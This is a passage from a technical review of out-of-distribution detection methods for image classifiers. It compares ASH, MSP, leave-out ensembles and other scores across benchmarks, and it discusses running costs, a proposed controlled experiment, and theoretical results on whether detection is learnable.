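Data augmentation alters training images, for example by distorting their colours, to give the network more varied examples of each class. Zhang and colleagues found that augmentation methods designed only to improve classification can also help detection. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised the MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.5%, and ASH's from 78.2% to 82.2%. ASH's gain of 4.0 percentage points is larger than its 2.2-point lead over the MSP without augmentation.

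Their explanation is that ordinary training lets a network rely on incidental features, such as fine patterns that happen to appear with a class. An OOD image can contain those patterns too. Varied training images make these patterns less reliable, so the network depends more on what the object looks like.

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their description of augmentation and post-hoc methods as complementary. All six kinds of augmentation they tried raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, two of them by less than 0.3 points, but five lowered its far-OOD AUROC. On ImageNet-200, only AugMix improved ASH's near-OOD result. RegMixup, which trains on blends of two different images, lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% while raising the MSP's from 83.3% to 84.1%. AugMix is therefore the only safe choice for ASH in these tests, since the effect of the other kinds depends on the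 data.

### Scores in the full-spectrum setting

On ImageNet-1K, counting altered images of known classes as in-distribution lowered the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 76.0% to 60.8% and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%.

The MSP does much worse on the altered images than these averages suggest. The ID pool has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, and an AUROC is an average over all ID images. If the ordinary images score 76.0% and the whole pool scores 60.8%, the altered images must score about 47%. This means the MSP gives a random altered image of a known class higher confidence than a random image of an unknown class slightly less than half the time. For the far-OOD sets, the same calculation gives about 61%. Most of the altered images are the 30,000 artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, so a benchmark with fewer renditions would show a smaller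 drop.

MOS, which sorts the known classes into groups and classifies within them, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2% on the near-OOD sets. AugMix with SHE had the best full-spectrum result, 69.7%. SHE scores an image by comparing its activations with a stored pattern for the predicted class. AugMix raised SHE's near-OOD result by 8.5 points but left its far-OOD result unchanged at 83%. No one has reported full-spectrum results for a leave-out ensemble. Its margin loss doesn't specifically train it to accept a drawing of a dog, since the left-out classes provide examples only of unfamiliar content.

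### Does the network decide which score wins?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer a more general explanation for the changing rankings. They propose that which detection score works best depends on how a network arranges its penultimate-layer activations and on how far the OOD images are from the known classes.

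The study tested 22 scores on two main kinds of network, VGG-13 (an older convolutional design) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The study sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by the distances between CLIP's image and text vectors.

Their main measure is the AUGRC, where lower is better. Images are accepted in order of the detector's confidence, and the AUGRC is the number of accepted failures as a share of all images, averaged over every cut-off. If the only failure among four images is an OOD image, ranking it last gives (0 + 0 + 0 + ¼)/4 = 0.06, and ranking it third gives 0.13. For each combination of network, known classes and distance, they then used a statistical test to look for the group of scores that were not significantly different from the best one.

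On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near-OOD images. On more distant images, scores based on the geometry of the activations, such as the distance to a decision boundary, did better. On the transformer, the best scores on OOD images were mostly those that, like ViM, measure how much of an activation vector falls outside the usual subspace. Activation shaping made little difference. On the convolutional networks, adding ASH-S was close to neutral, and adding ReAct made the average AUGRC worse.

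Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these rankings with a property called neural collapse. Late in training, the activations of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. VGG-13 came close to this state, but the transformer did not. Networks with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar rankings of the scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

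They then used collapse to pick detectors in advance. They trained a simple model on results from the VGG-13 networks to predict which scores suit which degree of collapse, then used it to shortlist scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks without any OOD data. Compared with always using the best single score, the shortlists cut the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% on near-OOD images and 80% on far-OOD images.

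That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because each shortlist contained about eight of the 22 scores and was judged by its best member. Against random shortlists of the same size, the reduction was 36% for near-OOD and 65% for far-OOD images. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists did about as well as random ones. The test images also included resized LSUN, which has known artefacts. The association with collapse looks real for related convolutional networks, but it does not yet provide a general way to choose a detector.

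The best detector can depend on how a network was trained, even when the architecture stays fixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a comparison of 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained with a different recipe, in which no detector was best for every network.

### Newer benchmark results

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that ASH's first place on ImageNet-1K doesn't hold for every architecture. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the same OpenOOD test sets with Swin-T, a small vision transformer, instead of ResNet-50. The average AUROC over the five sets was 82.5% for the MSP, practically the same for AdaSCALE (82.6%), and lower for SCALE (71.1%) and ASH (45.4%). The paper's own score, VNS, had the lowest average FPR95, at 39.2%, compared with 57.9% for the MSP and 94.8% for ASH. However, another method did better than VNS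 on iNaturalist, and the nearest-neighbour score did better on Textures.

Changing the data can reorder the methods just as much. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research. Gram, a method that checks whether features occur together in the usual way, had an average AUROC of 95.5% on it, ahead of ViM at 93.1%. In OpenOOD v1.5, Gram was one of the weakest methods, with an AUROC of 58.7% on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets and 61.7% on ImageNet-1K's.

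The hardest recent test is *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from September 2026. Its 655 OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, where the original annotators had mislabelled them. New annotators found that each one shows something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The OOD images were collected the same way as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on differences in style or source.

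The benchmark covers eight supervised networks and 21 post-hoc detectors, including ReAct, DICE, ASH-S and SCALE. The best combination still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images, and on ResNet-50 the best detector accepted 80.2%. Variants of the Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 on six of the eight networks. Methods that alter activations or weights were the weakest group and didn't come first on any network, even ResNet-50, where they usually lead. With so few images, the standard error of an FPR95 is up to two points, which is too small to affect these conclusions. (Vision-language models with suitable extra labels did better, but the best of them still accepted 51%.)

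With the same network, EVA02-L, the best detector accepted 16.9% of the images in NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, but 65.0% of those in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Leave-out training should suit *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, because its left-out classes, like the unknown classes in that benchmark, come from the same source as the known ones. Nobody has tried it there, though, and outlier exposure gained little on ImageNet-200, where the outliers also came from the same source as the known classes.

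### Running costs

Activation shaping needs much less computation and storage. The table lists the number of network passes each method needs per image and the storage it requires, using ResNet-50 as an example.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per image | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy score | 1 | 1 forward | 25.6 million |
| ASH or SCALE | 1 | 1 forward, plus a percentile | 25.6 million |
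| ODIN | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward | 25.6 million |
| Ordinary ensemble of five | 5 | 5 forward | 128 million |
| Leave-out, three groups | 3 | 6 forward, 3 backward | 77 million |
| Leave-out, five groups | 5 | 10 forward, 5 backward | 128 million |

The nudge requires each leave-out classifier to run a backward pass and a second forward pass. A backward pass takes at least about as long as a forward pass, so five classifiers need roughly 15 times as much computation per image as one plain classifier. Running them in parallel on five processors could reduce the time per image to about three passes.

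Training a leave-out ensemble of five classifiers takes more than five times as much computation as training one ordinary network. With CIFAR split into five groups, each classifier has 40,000 ID images and 10,000 left-out ones. If every batch of ID images comes with an equally large batch of left-out images, one pass through the ID data processes 80,000 images instead of the usual 50,000. The five classifiers together then take about eight times the computation of one ordinary network.

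Vyas and colleagues recommend using three groups when computing time is critical. This saves 40% of the passes, but in their ablation both detection and classification were worse with three groups. Dropping the nudge would save two thirds of the passes but harm detection more.

Zhang and colleagues, who timed batches of 200 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50, list ASH among the methods that can slow a classifier down by orders of magnitude. The slowdown more likely comes from the benchmark's code than from the method. Finding the largest 10% of 2,048 activations takes very little computation compared with the billions of multiplications in the network, and RAS, which sorts all of an image's activations, added only 6% to the running time of a ResNet-18.

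Distance methods can require much more storage than ASH. A nearest-neighbour detector that keeps 2,048 activations for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images needs about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while ASH stores only its pruning percentage, p.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would separate the effects of the number of networks, the training and the treatment at test time, which the published results mix together. Researchers could train five ordinary networks and five leave-out networks with the same architecture and schedule, then score both groups with and without ASH, and with and without the input nudge. That gives eight combinations, each with five networks.

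| Training | Plain | With ASH | With the nudge | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary networks | Ordinary ensemble | Shaped ensemble | Ensemble with ODIN's nudge | Shaped and nudged |
| Five leave-out networks | Margin loss alone | Shaped leave-out | The 2018 method | Everything combined |

Comparing the two rows in any column would show what leaving classes out adds. Comparing columns would show what shaping adds, and whether it still helps after leave-out training. Applying ASH to one of the ordinary networks would also give single-network results without extra training, which is the comparison that matters to an engineer with a limited budget.

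All eight combinations should use the same detection score, such as the energy score, with the original leave-out score as a separate check. ASH-S can multiply one network's logits far more than another's, so each network's scores would need to be rescaled using in-distribution validation images before averaging, or a single network could dominate the result.

Researchers should use the same validation outliers to choose every setting, including p, the choice of saved network and the size of the nudge. The test sets should include OpenOOD's near and far sets, noise, altered images of known classes, and new classes from the same source as the known ones. For the last group, researchers could train on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and hold out the other 20 completely, so that no leave-out classifier is trained on them, even as outliers.

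The comparison would need more than one split of the classes, because leave-out's results on noise varied so much between splits. Five splits would take 25 leave-out networks and 25 ordinary ones for each architecture and set of known classes. The architectures should include a DenseNet, on which ASH has worked with CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18, on which it has failed. With small CIFAR networks, this is a modest amount of computing by current standards.

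## Can a classifier trained only on known classes recognise unknown ones?

A fair comparison would show which method catches more outliers in a given set of tests, but not whether an engineer could rely on either for inputs nobody had anticipated. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a detector can't reliably identify such inputs if it uses only the features or outputs of a classifier trained on the known classes. The extended version of their paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reports the experiments in detail.

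### What training leaves undetermined

Suppose two networks learn to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, and they produce the same outputs as each other for every training image. One gives dogs the same features as cats, while the other gives dogs distinct features. Both have the same training loss, so the training data provides no reason to prefer the network that could recognise dogs as unknown. How a trained network represents dogs is a by-product of its design and of whatever helped it classify the known classes.

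Detection scores therefore measure something related to the question but different from it. Distance scores measure whether the features are unusual. The MSP measures how sure the classifier is of its chosen class. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

ID data can provide an estimate of p(x | ID), but the other terms depend on the outliers.

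Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that are single numbers. ID values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the score is the true ID density, −2 and 2 get the same score, and the AUROC is 85.5%. A cruder score that rates larger numbers as more likely to be OOD reaches 92.1%. If the OOD mean were −2 instead, the cruder score would fall to 7.9% and the density would stay at 85.5%. The density is not the best score in either case, but it is a sensible choice when we don't know which case applies.

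Li and colleagues found the same effect with real features, taken from a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, the score's Gaussian model fit the in-distribution features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. ImageNet-OOD is a test set of photographs from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000.

### Overlapping and distracting features

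To test whether new classes share features with known ones, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they plotted the two main directions of variation in its features, dogs almost entirely overlapped with cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

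Networks with two or three classes need few features, so these are favourable cases for the argument. Li and colleagues therefore also examined four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network and OOD set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both. When tested on features it had not seen, even the oracle made errors on the harder sets.

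They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC an "irreducible error" for any feature-based method. The shortfall is good evidence that the ID and OOD features overlap, but it isn't a strict limit, because the oracle is linear. Suppose a single feature is close to 0 for ID images and close to either −3 or 3 for OOD images. No linear score does much better than guessing, but the distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly.

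Existing detectors fell well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues traced much of the gap to irrelevant features. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then applied the Mahalanobis score to only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever worked best. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average and closed nearly the whole gap in the vision transformers. But the 32 directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. An engineer who doesn't know what the outliers will look like therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

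Part of the gap is unavoidable because the oracle learns from labelled examples of the same outliers used in the test. Training on them in advance would probably let it beat even a detector that made the best possible use of ID data.

Scores based on the logits have a different weakness, which is that a classifier can be unsure about an image even when it knows the classes shown. For example, it should be unsure how to label a photograph of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet images that annotators had given several labels, and logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers made the opposite error on the striped patterns in Textures. They were as confident about these as about ID images, so detection was close to chance.

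Similar errors occurred in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the examples in SNLI, a set built from image captions. SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so a detector of new classes arguably should accept it, which makes this result weaker evidence of error. The model also accepted 83% to 88% of the examples in QNLI, which come from a question-answering task.

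### Ensembles, outlier exposure and an extra class

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't solve the problem. Members of an ensemble disagree because limited data leaves their weights uncertain. As the in-distribution data grows, both the uncertainty and the disagreement shrink, even though there are as many unfamiliar inputs as before.

Their test used a Bayesian last layer as a stand-in for an ensemble. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Gaussian distribution over its possible weights. With more training data, that distribution narrowed, and detection got worse until it was nearly as poor as with a single set of weights.

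This doesn't fully apply to deep ensembles, whose members learn different features as well as different last layers. Two deep networks can agree on every familiar image and still differ on dogs, because the training data doesn't determine how they represent dogs. This is the central point of Li and colleagues' own argument, and it suggests that the networks could still disagree even with unlimited ID data. But they may also make the same mistake, so disagreement isn't guaranteed.

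To test outlier exposure, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the TIN-597 outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. Accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10% across three test sets. They also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of less than half a point with the same outliers. The drop on altered images matters more, because it means that outlier exposure can improve detection while causing more mistakes on inputs the classifier should handle.

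How well an explicit "unseen" class works also depends on the choice of training outliers. In the earlier experiment with keyboards and porcupines, it worked for new classes that resembled the training outliers and failed for those closer to the known classes. Li and colleagues consider an extra class the most natural fix, but only where engineers can collect outliers representative of those the system will encounter. They doubt this is possible in applications such as self-driving cars, where each unexpected input may be different.

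### Leave-out training and shaping under the same argument

Li and colleagues tested neither leave-out ensembles nor ASH, so what their argument implies for these methods is a matter of inference.

A leave-out ensemble for aeroplanes, cats and trucks has three classifiers, each leaving out one class. The classifier that leaves out cats learns to be unsure about them, while the other two learn to recognise them. If all three represent dogs as they represent cats, a dog gets the same three scores as a cat and the ensemble accepts it. Leave-out training rewards features that separate the known classes from one another, but it doesn't directly reward features that separate them from a class absent from the data.

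The more classes a classifier knows, the more likely it is that some distinction it has learned will also pick out a new class. This fits the 2019 rerun on CIFAR-100, in which leave-out did well on the animals and vehicles of STL-10 but badly on house numbers. The success on STL-10 depended on those particular images, though, and the training method doesn't guarantee it for others.

Shaping has a stricter limit because ASH and SCALE compute new activations from the old ones, so they can't separate two images whose activations are identical. They can only make existing differences easier for the energy score to use. Because shaping is non-linear, it might separate images that the linear oracle confuses, so we can't determine from the oracle's errors exactly how much shaping could improve detection. Wang and Xiao proved that no shaping rule can help against every kind of outlier, so ASH's good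 results on ImageNet depend on which outliers the benchmark contains.

### When is detection learnable?

The experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could succeed with the same data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, approached this mathematically, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC. An algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and returns a rule that either classifies an input or rejects it. If a fraction α of test inputs are OOD, the rule's risk is

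R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

where R_in and R_out are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable for a family of ID–OOD pairs if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

If the family contains every possible pair, detection isn't learnable for any non-trivial set of rules, because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. If α, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD, is 10%, accepting everything in the overlap gives an error rate of 5%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If α is 90%, the two figures swap. The right choice depends on α, and ID examples contain no information about α.

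Detection remains unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, because after any finite sample, the spaces between the training examples might contain either OOD inputs or ID inputs that haven't appeared yet. Fang and colleagues proved this for rules of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that it holds even with no limit on the rules' complexity, and even if the number of examples needed is allowed to differ between distributions.

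Further assumptions restore learnability, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | Not in general |
| No overlap, and finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
| A fixed minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Yes |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for either ID or OOD inputs | Yes |
| Finitely many possible ID distributions, with inputs in a bounded region | Only if, for each one, a single rule is nearly the best for it and for every OOD distribution that might accompany it |

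Digital images meet the condition of finitely many inputs, but there are about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible colour images of CIFAR size. A simple algorithm for the finite case accepts the images it has seen and rejects all others, so it would need an impractically large amount of training data.

The fixed gap is more useful because it describes far-OOD detection. If every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from every ID input, a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example without ever accepting an OOD input. With training examples at 1 and 2 and a gap of 0.3, it accepts values from 0.7 to 1.3 and from 1.7 to 2.3. It wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that a single sample size works for all distributions in the family if the ID inputs also lie within a region of limited diameter. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour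 score succeeds under similar conditions, given enough data.

Near-OOD detection remains an open question in this theory because similar classes may overlap. The theorems also concern gaps between inputs, while most detectors work with features. Photographs of dogs and cats may never overlap as images, but a distance score can't separate them if the network maps them to the same features.

The impossibility results cover the worst case in a very large family of distributions. They rule out an algorithm that works for all of them, but they don't predict how often a detector will fail on photographs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, but leave identifying those properties to later work.

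### Replies to the argument

**Detectors already do well on far-OOD images.** Both theory and experiment support this reply. Li and colleagues use the MSP as a representative detector because they consider it highly competitive, but ASH did much better on OpenOOD's far sets for ImageNet-1K. The MSP results from Li and colleagues therefore understate how well a detector can handle images that look clearly different. ASH's lead was small on the near sets, though, and an engineer can't assume that unexpected inputs will be far-OOD.

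**The features contain information that existing scores don't use.** Yang and colleagues built CORE on this idea. It splits an image's feature vector into a part that points along the predicted class's weight vector, which determines that class's logit, and a remainder at right angles to it. CORE compares the direction of the remainder with the average direction for training images of the same class, then puts the result and the energy score on the same scale and adds them.

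Suppose the weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 0). Images with features (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) both have a "cat" logit of 3, but their remainders are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). If the remainders of real cats usually point along the second axis, the first image matches perfectly and the second doesn't match at all. Over five combinations of network and ID data, CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9%, against 80.6% for the energy score. So ID data alone can be enough to detect differences that the logits miss. But training doesn't ensure that new classes have different remainders, and CORE can't distinguish a new class from a known one if their full feature vectors are the same.

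**Some failures come from faulty tests.** Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an example by accident while checking a detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos served as the outliers in a collection of scanned documents, because the network had been trained on memos and the detector's reference data also contained them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training and reference data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran describes the work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument.

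This mistake doesn't explain the wider pattern. Balachandran's check for it flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairings, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the task. In 19 settings without the mistake, a linear classifier given labelled outliers had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. This agrees with the oracle experiments, and the same caution applies to the comparison.

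Li and colleagues accept that broader pretraining helps, but it did not supply all the missing features in their tests. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's FPR95 fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 network, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled web images. Even with that network, the linear oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection produced a sudden improvement, but ImageNet-OOD comes from that collection, so those networks had already seen the supposedly unknown classes.

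The newest networks still miss many hard outliers. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best result for a supervised classifier came from a linear layer on top of DINOv3-7B, a still larger network of the same family. It outperformed a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, but still accepted almost two thirds of these outliers as known classes.

Better training on the known classes does not reliably improve detection of unknown ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Across these networks, the correlation between classification accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.04. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly.

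**A detector only needs to catch the classifier's mistakes.** *ImageNet-OOD* contrasts this goal, called failure detection, with the older goal of finding new classes. The classifier's uncertainty about the label is a much better measure for failure detection than for finding new classes.

The results of Krumpl and colleagues show how much the goal matters. The table gives average AUROCs for three scores. The last column assumes that half of all failures are misclassified ID images and half are OOD images, so it is the average of the first two columns.

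| Score | Correct ID against misclassified ID | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct ID against all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| Gram | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 69.9% |

Gram separates OOD images from ID images equally well whether or not the classifier got the ID images right. That makes it the best of the three at telling misclassified ID images from OOD ones, and the worst at catching failures in general. The MSP is the worst at the first task and the best at the second. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers has good reason to prefer the MSP, even though it often confuses a hard-to-classify image of a cat with an image of an unknown animal.

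The MSP still misses confident errors when the goal is to detect failures. A classifier without a dog class is wrong about every dog, so a failure detector has to flag them all. But if the network gives a dog the features of a typical cat, the MSP will be as high as it is for the cat, and the detector won't flag the dog.
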